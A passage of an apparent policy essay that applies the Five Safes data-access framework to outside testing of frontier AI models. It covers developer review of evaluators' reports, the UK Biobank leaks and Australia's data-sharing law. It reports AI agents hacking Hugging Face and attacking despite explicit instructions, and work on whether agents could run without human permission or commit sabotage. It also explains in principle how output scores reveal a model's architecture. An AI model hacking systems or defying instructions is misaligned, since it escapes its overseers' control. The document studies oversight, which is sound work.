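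The two sides could resolve this conflict by having an independent body hold the log of prompts and answers. That body would run automatic checks for misuse and open the log to the developer only on grounds agreed beforehand. The developer would still see how much an evaluator was using the model. AISI and Anthropic adopted a limited version of this when they investigated the July incident. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, a small number of researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. These terms applied after the test was over. During a test, the independent body would also need the power to suspend access immediately, because a misused model could do harm before the two sides had agreed to open the log.

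## Safe outputs: what may leave, and who checks it

Even with a secure setting and a well-kept log, someone has to decide which results an evaluator may take out. Secure statistics laboratories use output checking, in which staff review each table or chart for details that could reveal confidential information before it leaves.

### Fixed rules and judgement

Suppose a researcher has counted the people in one district who have a rare disease, and the laboratory requires at least 10 people in each cell.

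| Age | Patients | What the checker releases |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3 | Withheld |
| 40 to 64 | 41 | 41 |
| 65 and over | 86 | 86 |
| Total | 130 | Withheld |

The checker withholds the first cell because neighbours might work out who the three patients are. The checker must also withhold the total, or anyone could recover the missing figure by subtraction (130 − 41 − 86 = 3).

Ten is a common minimum, but *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) calls the choice of number an unsolved problem. A higher minimum blocks more harmless results, and a lower one lets through more that are revealing.

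Some laboratories treat the minimum as a fixed rule. Ritchie and Elliot's *Principles- Versus Rules-Based Output Statistical Disclosure Control In Remote Access Environments* lists certainty as an advantage of this approach, and a presentation by Hundepool adds that less experienced staff can apply it. But a fixed rule takes no account of what a number means. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a zero. A table showing that nobody in a region earns more than a certain amount reveals something about everyone who lives there, while a table showing that nobody born without a particular organ has cancer of that organ reveals nothing.

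Other laboratories therefore judge each case and use the minimum only as a starting point. A researcher can ask for an exception by showing that the result discloses nothing confidential, that it matters, and that the request is exceptional. The checker makes the final decision, so both researchers and checkers need training. Research can produce almost any kind of output, and Statistics Denmark's *Statistical disclosure control and output checking* asks whether it is "mission impossible" to write rules for every kind.

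### Responses and findings

When the asset is a model, "output" can mean the model's responses, which reach the evaluator during the test, or the evaluator's findings, which reach the developer, a government or the public afterwards. Output checking in a statistics laboratory mostly corresponds to checking the findings.

Checking responses before the evaluator sees them is difficult, because removing every dangerous answer from a test of dangerous capabilities would leave nothing to measure. A program could instead grade the answers on the developer's servers and release only the scores, much as OpenSAFELY releases only aggregated results. But the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that a language model used to count refusals may misclassify them systematically, and suggests that people check a sample. Someone other than the developer therefore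 needs to read at least some of the raw responses.

### Harmless answers that add up

A set of answers can also reveal something that no single answer does. Statisticians have long had this problem with published tables. Suppose one table gives the average salary of a firm's 25 employees as £40,000, and another gives the average for the 24 employees who are not directors as £38,000. Both averages cover more than 10 people, but together they reveal the only director's salary:

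(25 × £40,000) − (24 × £38,000) = £88,000

Checkers call this differencing. The software that Preen and colleagues describe tests each result as the researcher produces it, but does not yet check for differencing between tables. That would require finding all the other relevant results, and laboratories often lack clear rules about which combinations to forbid.

Charnock and colleagues warn that an interface that returns word probabilities can also reveal a model's size and architecture. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and calculates all the scores from a smaller set of internal numbers. Imagine a tiny model with four possible words and two internal numbers, a and b, whose scores are always a, b, a + b and a − b. One prompt might produce the scores 5, 2, 7 and 3, and another 1, 4, 5 and −3. After many prompts, an outsider will notice that the third score is always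 the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always the first minus the second. Only two of the four scores can vary freely, so the model must have two internal numbers. Real models have thousands, and interfaces usually return probabilities rather than raw scores, but an outsider who collects enough lists can use the same principle.

Even without probabilities, a large collection of a model's answers can be used to train an imitation of it. A single answer, such as one about tax law, is of almost no use for this.

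A developer can make both kinds of leak harder by rounding the probabilities, showing only the most likely words or capping the number of queries. A cap should apply to the evaluator's whole organisation, because colleagues with separate logins could pool their answers. But evaluators need large samples. As the earlier calculation showed, ruling out a rate of one dangerous answer per thousand takes about 3,000 answers, all of them harmless. A cap well below that would protect the model but make the safety test less informative.

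### Findings that no count can clear

A check on findings might look for four kinds of material. The table below combines the risks already described with the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice on what to withhold. The last column is an inference.

| Material | Example | Who could suffer | Would a delay help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Details of how the developer trained the model | The developer | Sometimes, as secrets lose their value |
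| Hazardous knowledge | Instructions the model gave for making a weapon | The public | Rarely |
| Unfixed weaknesses | A prompt that gets past the filters | The public and the developer | Yes, if the developer can fix the weakness |
| Personal data | A real person's address in a transcript | That person | No |

Evaluators also have to keep their tests out of later models' training data, so the institute recommends leaving a large part of each test set unpublished.

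A minimum count works for a table of patients because each additional patient makes the others harder to identify. A transcript's length gives no similar protection, since hundreds of pages may be harmless apart from one line that contains a password or a missing step in a dangerous procedure.

A rule that withholds small counts would do the opposite of what the checker wants when an output reports a weakness in a model. Suppose one prompt defeats a model's filters in 3 of 300 attempts and another does so in all 300. A rule that withheld counts below 10 would block the report of the unreliable attack and release the report of the one that worked every time.

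In 2026, OpenAI nevertheless limited how many transcript excerpts could be published. It had invited outside researchers to investigate an incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. A limit like this makes some sense as a protection against imitation, because imitating a model requires a large volume of its output. But it doesn't ensure that each excerpt is safe to release, so someone still had to read all 30.

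### When the reviewer is also the subject

No rule can clear a finding automatically, so much depends on who makes the judgement. A checker in a statistics laboratory mainly protects third parties and usually has little to gain from blocking an economist's conclusion. A developer reviewing an evaluator's report may be protecting the public from a dangerous method, but may also be protecting its own reputation. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" as a security risk, alongside leaks that could help attackers. A reviewer who accepted that classification could remove almost any bad result on security grounds.

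In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators who test models before release. The contracts allow evaluators to use their work for non-commercial research and publication if it is "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing prior to any publication". Confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that is not public when the evaluator proposes to publish, but not results from the publicly available version. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

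Under these terms, results from a reduced-safeguard version remain confidential even after the ordinary version goes on sale, because the public never gets the version that the evaluator tested. OpenAI can therefore hold back the most informative results about dangerous capabilities the longest. OpenAI says that its review is meant to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on an evaluation's results. The published excerpts do not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse approval or set a deadline for its answer.

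Other developers have disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute collected the terms for models that were current in autumn 2025, partly from the companies' survey answers.

| Developer | Terms for publishing outside evaluations |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Approval needed for tests before release; none needed for independent tests of the released model |
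| Google DeepMind | The company's own experts write the reports, using the evaluators' analyses and data |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is released |

OpenAI also makes the final decision about which parts of an evaluator's report to include in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confidentiality agreements among the elements of a good outside assessment, but does not list a right to publish. It leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work.

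### What developers have removed

METR's reports give the clearest evidence of how review works in practice. METR (2025) examined OpenAI's tests of whether fine-tuning could make gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, dangerous. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and asked for one material change. METR had mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

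The passage was about METR's request for clear criteria to decide when a model is highly capable in a dangerous field. METR removed the comparison but kept its criticism that OpenAI had not published such criteria. Readers still learned what METR thought, but lost some of the evidence about how OpenAI had responded. A confidentiality rule can have this effect even if nobody intends to hide anything embarrassing.

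Sato, a METR staff member, listed three kinds of material removed from METR's report on GPT-5: details of a checklist that OpenAI had completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that the cuts had not affected the report's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable for a document that was not meant as formal oversight.

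METR negotiated more freedom for a later project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, although each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information. The companies received a draft as notice one week before the planned publication date. METR says that in its earliest pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

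The new terms still gave the companies a lot of influence. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without public notice. METR acknowledges it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It depends on good relations with developers, and says this affected which redactions it challenged. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases.

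Confidentiality can also affect the analysis before anyone edits the text. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who helped run the risk assessment recalls that a small group within METR worked on the analysis for months while no one else there could see and discuss all the information. When the redactions were finished and the group could talk to more people, new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up.

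### Comparing the remedies

Developers and evaluators could limit this influence in several ways. The table compares five, and its judgements are inferences from the cases above.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Listed grounds for redaction | Cuts made only because a finding is unwelcome | The developer interprets a ground too broadly |
| Deadline for review | Delay until after a launch | A hurried reviewer misses a hazard or cuts too much |
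| Notice that text is missing | Readers taking an edited report for a complete one | Readers cannot judge what they cannot see |
| Independent checker | The developer judging its own cuts | The checker depends on the developer for future work |
| Full report to a regulator | Important findings reaching nobody who can act | The public still does not learn them, or the extra copy leaks |

Anthropic combined three of these in 2025, when it asked METR to check the redactions in its report on the risk that its own models might commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred and gave two grounds for redacting text, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR read the redacted and unredacted versions and considered how extensive the redactions were, whether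 the stated grounds justified them, whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the cuts reasonable on the whole. Its conclusions relied on some of the removed information, about how the capabilities of Anthropic's models differed, so it asked Anthropic to summarise that information, and Anthropic did. The checker therefore improved what the public could read without exposing the details. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low, so the case does not show what would happen if the checker wanted to publish something damaging and the developer refused. METR was still reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in November 2026, according to its list of publications.

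A notice that text is missing is easier to provide, since it needs no second organisation. At the top of its 2026 risk report, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that several interesting details were removed without individual notes. Marking each cut where it occurs is more informative, because readers can see which argument has lost some of its support.

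Deadlines work best if the evaluator can publish when the developer doesn't reply. With METR's one-week notice, a company that failed to reply could not hold up the report. If an evaluator needs written approval, a developer can delay publication just by not answering. The notice period has to be long enough for specialists to find real hazards, and a week may be too short for thousands of pages of transcripts.

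A list of what a reviewer may not remove would also help. The Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks every evaluation should report its purpose, its method, the model version, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. Its example is a model that scores 83% on 100 questions, with a margin of error from 74% to 89%. A reviewer who kept the score but cut the margin would make the result look more certain than it is, even without changing any conclusions.

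A full report to a regulator matters most when the public version must omit a lot. The institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. An evaluator could describe a weakness in general terms to the public and send the working method to the other two. The contract excerpts OpenAI published allow evaluators to disclose information when the law requires it, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A law requiring evaluators to send full reports to a regulator could therefore be compatible with such contracts, while a voluntary arrangement would need the developer's agreement.

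None of these remedies deals fully with a company that withdraws before there is a report to edit. Readers of the 2026 risk report know that four companies took part, but cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left. A public register could solve this if evaluators entered each project before they had any results, because people could then see when a company had withdrawn.

### When publication should wait

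Some findings should not be published immediately, even if they would embarrass the developer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that full details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". Attackers could use it the same day, but the developer might need weeks to train and test a new filter. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often warn the maker first for the same reason.

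The case for delaying publication is much stronger for the method than for the fact that a weakness exists. Suppose evaluators get past a model's biological weapons filter in 40 of 50 attempts. They could immediately send the transcripts to the developer and a government institute, and tell the public only the failure rate. Customers and officials would then know not to rely on the filter. If the weakness were so simple that the announcement alone would help people find it, the announcement could also wait a few days.

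A delay also needs an end date, or a developer could keep a finding secret by never fixing the problem. On that date, the evaluators could publish a general account of the method, and someone other than the developer could decide whether to allow more time. The dangerous answers should usually stay private, because a recipe for a weapon is just as useful after the filter is fixed.

Delay helps less with models whose weights are public, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Evaluators of such a model need to report before release, as METR did with its recommendations on gpt-oss-120b, while the developer can still change the model or decide not to release it.

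## The criticism that the framework legitimises weak controls

Deadlines, delays and independent checkers protect people only if they are strict enough. The Five Safes prompts a custodian to consider such controls but does not specify how strict they must be. Culnane and colleagues argue that this omission causes harm, because a custodian with weak controls can work through the five questions and call the result safe. They wrote in 2020, when the Australian government was consulting on a bill to put the framework into federal law. Green and Ritchie replied in 2023, with Ritchie defending a framework he had devised.

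### No standard of safety

Culnane and colleagues object that the framework has no scale for measuring how safe an arrangement is. Unless a custodian admits nobody or deletes the data, any arrangement is safe only to some degree. They contrast this with cryptography, where specialists rate an encryption key as secure until a certain date against an attacker with certain resources. A custodian who calls a dataset safe has not said who it is safe from or for how long.

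They also think the word "safe" directs attention to the wrong things. A cyclist can wear a helmet, check the lights and pass a proficiency test, but the main danger is still other people's driving, so the cyclist would do better to think about the route, the weather and the traffic. The equivalent danger for a confidential dataset is all the other data that somebody could link to it.

Green and Ritchie call this criticism a straw man. They say critics read "safe" as an absolute standard, show that no such standard can exist, and then dismiss the framework for lacking one. In their view, the five dimensions are "scales, not targets". They also doubt that anyone could supply a useful measure of safety. Software can calculate the chance of identifying someone in a file to many decimal places, but only after an analyst has guessed the attacker's motives, knowledge, time and access to other data.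 A secure laboratory also has different kinds of risk from a licensed download, so a custodian cannot move smoothly from one to the other.

The straw-man charge is only partly fair, because Culnane and colleagues themselves say that safety is a matter of degree. They object that nobody has defined the degrees. Green and Ritchie argue well against a single score, but a custodian can set a minimum without one by forbidding particular combinations. Green and Ritchie mention one such proposal, from Boniface and co-authors, who would accept only full anonymisation for data released without restriction. A rule like this identifies a failure without measuring how safe anything is. The framework itself contains no such rules, so this criticism still holds.

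Some adopters also describe the framework as more than it is. ADVANCE's *The Five Safes Framework*, a page for participants in a British medical study, calls it "a set of established standards". OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access* describes "5 independent dimensions", although Green and Ritchie insist that the dimensions are not independent. OpenSAFELY's controls are strong, so a loose description does not prove that an adopter's controls are weak. But a patient reading either page could easily think that the name guarantees some level of protection.

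### Barriers and promises

Culnane and colleagues also complain that the framework does not favour strong technical measures over weak ones. The measure they mention most is differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that one person's record has little effect on what anybody can learn. For every possible result, it guarantees that

chance of the result with the person's record ≤ e^ε × chance of the result without it

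In differential privacy, the custodian chooses a parameter, ε, that limits how much including one person's record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, including the record makes any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. This limit holds whatever else an attacker knows, whereas k-anonymity depends on guesses about the attacker's other sources. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for its 2020 census. Under the Five Safes, a custodian could use differential privacy or only delete the names, and describe the data as safe in either case.

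Green and Ritchie cite work by Bailie showing that differential privacy can solve the problem of disclosive outputs. Bailie adds that the most efficient value of ε depends on the controls in the other dimensions. This is reasonable because a smaller ε protects people better but makes the statistics less accurate. However, a custodian can truthfully say it uses differential privacy even when the guarantee is weak. If ε is 5, for example, a result may be up to 148 times as likely with a person's record as without it.

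That reply deals with one technique, but the complaint is broader. A contract that forbids copying and a computer system that prevents it can both appear under "safe settings", and the framework gives custodians no reason to prefer the system, even when they could afford one.

Controls can fail together. Culnane and colleagues consider a custodian who has doubts about a researcher and tries to compensate with other controls. The custodian could review the project more strictly, but would have to rely on the researcher's own description of it. Remote access keeps the file on the custodian's computers, but the researcher could record the screen. Culnane and colleagues conclude that the framework is more like a house of cards than a graphic equaliser, because one failure can bring down the rest.

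Green and Ritchie agree that the dimensions depend on each other. How much damage one failure does depends on which controls the custodian has chosen. Suppose that vetting and a contract would each stop 90% of attempted misuse. If they failed independently, both would fail in only 1% of cases:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But someone willing to deceive a vetting panel is probably also willing to break a contract. If the same people defeat both controls, 10% of the misuse gets through and the contract adds nothing. A system that blocks downloads does not rely on the researcher's honesty, so it still limits the damage when vetting fails. In the ONS laboratory, a dishonest researcher could take away only what they could memorise. The house of cards description therefore fits Five Safes arrangements that rely entirely on researchers keeping their promises, but it is too harsh to apply to all of them.

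### Judging the risk once

Culnane and colleagues say the framework considers risk at a single moment and should require repeated assessment, with serious consequences for anyone who stops meeting the conditions. A file that nobody can link to named people today may become linkable next year if somebody publishes another dataset. Projects also change, and one often leads to another with a different purpose.

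Green and Ritchie discuss a similar point from the Australian Computer Society, which proposed adding a "safe lifecycle" and a "safe response" to the five dimensions. They think both fit within the existing dimensions. Plans for staff and computer systems normally include a policy for breaches, for instance, and Green and Ritchie teach researchers to treat collection, processing and analysis as separate problems. They concede that an extra heading might make an organisation address an issue it would otherwise ignore.

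Good custodians may well do all this, but the framework doesn't specify when to ask its five questions again. The criticism therefore still holds, although an expiry date on each approval would largely address it. An expiry date helps much less once researchers have downloaded the data, because the custodian can reassess the risk but can't get the copies back.

### Privacy law

Australian privacy law already lets organisations share personal information with consent, for a purpose related to the original one, or where another law authorises it. Culnane and colleagues worry that the Five Safes could displace these rules and so weaken people's rights. If the framework instead operated alongside the rules, they think it would add another set of vague tests. South Australia had put the framework into legislation despite having no privacy law for its public sector.

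Green and Ritchie include lawfulness in the question about projects. Other authors proposed a separate "safe law" dimension because, they argued, the law sets an absolute standard. Green and Ritchie replied that modern data protection laws instead require a judgement about whether a combination of safeguards is appropriate, as the framework does.

This is the weakest of the criticisms, because it describes what a legislature might do with the framework rather than what the framework requires. Australia's 2022 federal law overrode various secrecy provisions but left the Privacy Act in force. South Australia supports the critics better, because a set of questions is a poor substitute for enforceable rights.

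### Ticking boxes

The critics say the framework encourages custodians to tick boxes, and Green and Ritchie accept that it can. They describe a hypothetical custodian that plans no ethics review, because it will give the data only to people it trusts, and plans to leave all the detail in the data, because its staff looked and found nobody they knew. Green and Ritchie say this custodian is using the Five Safes, "but not necessarily to good effect". They also mention a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless.

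The framework's defenders mainly argue that it is a way of reasoning about access and was never a standard. They call it "an empty structure, by design" and blame failures on how people apply it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the five questions should produce a decision by themselves. The questions help a competent team notice what it has forgotten, and lawyers and computer specialists can use them to discuss the same problem.

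But accepting this defence means accepting much of the criticism. If a reckless plan and a careful one can both use the framework, an outsider learns almost nothing about a custodian's controls from hearing that it uses the framework. The organisation that called itself compliant was presumably trying to reassure someone, and citing the framework was a respectable way to do so. More detailed specifications, such as SATRE for secure research environments, now include criteria that an assessor can check.

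### The custodian's interests

Culnane and colleagues also argue that the framework serves governments that want to exploit their data more than it serves the citizens the data describe. It leaves organisations to regulate themselves, even if they have no experience of doing so or are under pressure to share data.

Green and Ritchie do not answer this criticism directly, but they describe the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, under which the UK Statistics Authority oversees the accreditation of projects, people, settings and outputs. This oversight is a real check on custodians, but it comes from the statute, so a custodian that adopts the Five Safes voluntarily has no such supervisor. The criticism therefore still holds, except for its assumption that custodians want to share too much. In Australia, they mostly wanted to share less.

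### Australia's data-sharing law

The Data Availability and Transparency Act, which came into force on 1 April 2022, turned the Five Safes into five "data sharing principles". It allowed federal bodies to share data with accredited government bodies and universities for research, policy and public services. In 2025 the finance minister appointed Stephen King to review the Act. King delivered the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025) that November, and the government tabled it in Parliament on 3 March 2026, according to Maddocks' *To share or not to share, DAT is the question* (2026).

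King found that the Act had not achieved its objectives. By September 2025, 40 organisations held accreditation, but the Act had produced only eight data-sharing agreements. All eight were between federal bodies building a single disability dataset, and those bodies said they would stop using the Act for it. No other request under the Act had succeeded. Federal agencies were willing to share data outside the Act, though. Officials who surveyed 19 of them in June 2024 counted over 11,000 agreements made by other routes.

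One reason was the amount of detail in the Act and its two codes, which set out nearly 70 requirements for a data-sharing agreement, although many applied only to certain projects. Several custodians spent heavily on understanding the Act, then decided that it did not cover what they wanted to do or that another route would be easier.

The other reason was that a custodian could refuse a request for any reason. It had to explain a refusal in writing, but nobody could overturn the decision. If several bodies controlled a dataset, each had a veto. Custodians also had little to gain from agreeing, because they did the work and would take the blame for a leak, while other people got the benefits of the research. An organisation could therefore pay for accreditation and still get no data. Some custodians demanded their own security assessments of organisations that the regulator had already assessed.

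King blamed the "very prescriptive, rules-based approach" in which legislators had embedded the five principles, rather than the principles themselves, which most of the people consulted considered suitable. King recommended keeping the five principles, replacing much of the detail with broader principles, and making sharing the default, with refusals open to review. Without these changes, King would let the Act expire in April 2027. The government is considering its response, according to the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act*.

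The Act is a poor test of whether the framework makes leaks more likely. The regulator had received no complaints about data shared under it, but only one dataset had been shared. The Act is more useful for judging the defence that poor results come from poor implementation. Green and Ritchie wrote in 2023 that Australia had taken the principles-based approach furthest, and expected its project to become a benchmark. King found that the Act consisted largely of rules. Green and Ritchie can fairly reply that the drafting was at fault, and King's wish to keep the principles supports that reply.

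Even so, the five principles did not help a researcher whose custodian was reluctant to approve a sound project, because none of the nearly 70 requirements obliged the custodian to approve it. Adding more conditions is therefore not enough to fix the vagueness that Culnane and colleagues criticise, and somebody must also be able to challenge the custodian's decision.

### The UK Biobank leaks

UK Biobank is a charity that holds information about the genes, health and habits of 500,000 volunteers in Britain. It has shared its data with over 22,000 researchers in 60 countries, and the data have supported more than 18,000 publications, according to Rocher and Morley's *Leaks from the UK Biobank undermine trust*.

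When UK Biobank began sharing data in 2012, approved researchers downloaded the files to their own computers. The charity says this was the only feasible way to share data on such a scale at the time. It removed names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers, vetted the researchers, and made them and their institutions sign a contract. It describes these measures as working "within the 'Five safes' framework". It later introduced a cloud platform where researchers could analyse the data remotely.

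On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported that some researchers had put UK Biobank participants' data on public websites. The data covered more than 400,000 people, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. With one volunteer's consent, a reporter found the volunteer's hospital diagnoses in the data, using only a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation.

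A rough calculation shows why so little information can be enough to identify a volunteer. Suppose 500,000 people's births are spread evenly over 400 months, so about 1,250 people share each birth month. If one person in 1,000 has had a particular operation at a particular time, on average only about one of those 1,250 will match. Removing names does not prevent this kind of search, and anyone who knows a volunteer well might know both their birth month and when they had the operation.

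UK Biobank replied that nobody had hacked it, that the researchers had posted the data unintentionally, and that it had no evidence of any participant "being unwillingly identified". The reporter's search does not contradict the last claim, since the volunteer had agreed to the search. But the reassurance is weak, because someone who looked up a neighbour in a public file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

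A more serious case followed within weeks, when UK Biobank told the government on 20 April that sellers were advertising its data on Chinese shopping sites owned by Alibaba. Three days later Ian Murray, a government minister, told the House of Commons that there were three listings, and that at least one appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). He said the data did not include names or contact details, and that the vendor did not believe anyone had bought any before the listings came down. The charity suspended access to its data and referred itself to the UK's privacy regulator.

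Three research institutions in China had legitimately downloaded the UK Biobank data that were listed for sale, according to an AFP report in The News, *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026). UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) confirms that the data came from the cloud platform and that removing and selling them breached the contract. The platform had let users remove data even though the contract prohibited it. The government asked the charity to keep access closed until it had a technical way to stop such downloads.

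In the House of Lords the following week, a speaker cited an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who had counted 198 known exposures of UK Biobank data since the previous summer. The speaker asked why technical barriers had not been in place from the start (Westminster Brief, *UK Biobank Data*). The count is one researcher's, and the exposures may not have been equally serious, but it is hard to attribute so many to a few careless people.

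### Governance theatre

UK Biobank's data on its volunteers were detailed enough to need something like a secure laboratory, but the controls resembled those for a licensed download. In *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, Green and Ritchie compare a secure system to a reference library, where people read the books but cannot take them home. UK Biobank operated more like a lending library, allowing some downloads even after it introduced its platform.

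medConfidential, a campaign group and a persistent critic of the charity, had raised the problem before the Alibaba listings. medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), from March, complains that no independent body had assessed whether UK Biobank satisfied the Five Safes, and that it seemed to have no output checking. After the Oversight Committee reported, medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* quoted the committee's account of the charity's controls. Under "safe outputs", the committee wrote that "all researchers' publications are reviewed". Under "safe settings", it referred to the contract.

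Both entries fill a heading without providing the control it normally implies. Reviewing publications may catch a revealing table in a journal article, but it does not protect a data file on a researcher's computer. A contract influences how people behave, so it belongs under "people", and listing it under "settings" makes one safeguard look like two. *Trust without safeguards*, an article from the BMJ Group, similarly criticises organisations that claim to run secure environments but lack the independent review of outputs that this implies.

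In *Performing trustworthiness* (2026), Green and Ritchie contrast governance theatre, which is displaying safeguards instead of having ones that work, with governance maturity. They regard UK Biobank's appeal to the Five Safes as largely performative. In their newspaper article, they make the same distinction between secure systems and "aspirational branding", and attribute much of the problem to researchers' lack of training and a culture that rewards sharing. They do not conclude that access to research data has gone too far.

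UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, has since apologised "unreservedly" to participants in a letter (Collins, 2026). The charity accepted all nine of the Oversight Committee's recommendations and set up a standing committee of its board, which is to be told of serious incidents within 24 hours. The platform was still closed in June, a considerable setback for researchers. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised the investigation for examining the whole chain of events rather than only the immediate cause.

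The UK Biobank case supports both sides of the argument about the framework. Anyone who had put the five questions to the charity and insisted on proper answers would have found the weakness, as Green and Ritchie would expect. But the charity could also truthfully say that it worked within the framework, which does not rule out downloads of detailed records. That is close to what Culnane and colleagues had warned about.

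### Why outsiders cannot tell the difference

*Signalling and rich trustworthiness in data-driven healthcare* (Goodman and Milne, 2024) offers an explanation of how theatre succeeds. The public can't directly observe whether an institution is trustworthy, so it has to rely on signals. If trustworthy and untrustworthy institutions can send the same signal, it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Biologists studying a similar problem in animals have found that a signal is more reliable when faking it takes more resources than an impostor can spare.

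Suppose that 60 of 100 custodians have sound controls and 40 have weak ones. If all 100 say that they follow the Five Safes, a volunteer who reads the claim still has a 60% chance of dealing with a sound custodian, exactly as before. Now suppose that an inspector visits, and passes 90% of the sound custodians and 20% of the weak ones. That makes 54 sound and 8 weak custodians with a pass:

chance that a custodian with a pass is sound = 54 / (54 + 8) ≈ 87%

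The inspection is informative because weak custodians pass it less often than sound ones. Cost matters only if it creates that difference. A weak custodian could spend heavily on a website about the Five Safes and still be just as hard to tell from a sound one.

Goodman and Milne give the hygiene rating that British restaurants receive from inspectors as an example of a better signal. A restaurant can earn a high score only by paying for good hygiene, and diners need to trust only the body that runs the scheme. Goodman and Milne acknowledge that a rating covers only what the inspectors look at, so a restaurant with a clean kitchen may still serve bad food. They also describe their argument as a theoretical step and have not tested it on data custodians.

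The names of these facilities add to the confusion. PHG Foundation's *Are data trusts trustworthy?* points out that terms such as "trusted research environment" imply that the facility deserves trust. Culnane and colleagues make a similar point about "safe", which sounds more reassuring than "low risk" even when both describe the same activity.

Because any custodian can claim to follow the Five Safes, the framework also weakens the incentive to improve controls. A custodian that pays people to check every output gets no more credit from the public than one that only publishes the five headings, and may be slower and more expensive to use. If a custodian with weak controls has a leak, people may also stop trusting those with sound controls. *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, from HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, still recommends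 the Five Safes but also calls for independent oversight and accreditation.

Accreditation is not enough if nobody has to act on it. In Australia, organisations went through a demanding assessment, so their accreditation was a fairly good signal, but custodians could still ignore it.

### Which failures would carry over to AI models

Nobody appears to have tested whether these criticisms hold for access to frontier models. The table sorts them by whether they depend on personal data, as inferred from the cases above.

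| Failure | With personal data | With a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum standard | A custodian can call almost any mix of controls safe | Carries over |
| Promises in place of barriers | A contract forbids copying that the system allows | Carries over, and the agent under test may also ignore its instructions |
| One-off judgement | New datasets make old ones easier to link | Carries over and happens faster, as each new model can do more |
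| Self-assessment | The custodian judges its own controls | Carries over in a worse form, because the developer is also under examination |
| Identification by linking records | A birth month and an operation reveal a patient | Depends on personal data, so it mainly affects user logs and training data |
| Conflict with privacy law | The framework may displace existing rights | Mostly depends on personal data |

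Differential privacy also applies mostly to personal data. It hides one person's contribution to a result, so it could protect users when a developer shares statistics from its logs. It does not protect against a model that explains how to attack a power station, because that danger does not come from any one person's record. The critics' wider point about barriers, however, applies fully to AI models. Meta's approval of researchers did not keep LLaMA's weights from leaking, and an explicit instruction did not always stop an agent from attacking in AISI's replays.

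The complaint about privacy law applies differently to AI models, because far less law governs access to frontier models than access to health records. A developer that adopted the Five Safes would have few existing rules to displace. Its position would be closer to that of South Australia, which put the framework into legislation without a privacy law alongside it. People might then mistake the five headings for regulation.

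UK Biobank's controls looked stricter than they were, and a developer's security could have the same fault. The largest difference is that a developer can also make outside scrutiny look deeper than it was. It could announce an independent evaluation under the Five Safes, with an approved project, vetted experts, a secure interface, a suitable version of the model and reviewed findings. That description could fit a thorough evaluation, or one in which the experts had four days with a version that refused the dangerous requests and the developer removed their main criticism from the report.

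Too little access is also a failure in statistics, as the Australian case shows, but the researchers there knew they had been refused. Readers of a shallow evaluation may believe that somebody has tested the model properly, and they are less likely to find out otherwise. UK Biobank's weakness became public because people could find the data online and sellers advertised them. If a test misses a dangerous capability, there is nothing for anyone to find until somebody uses it.

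## A worked access scheme with requirements that can be failed

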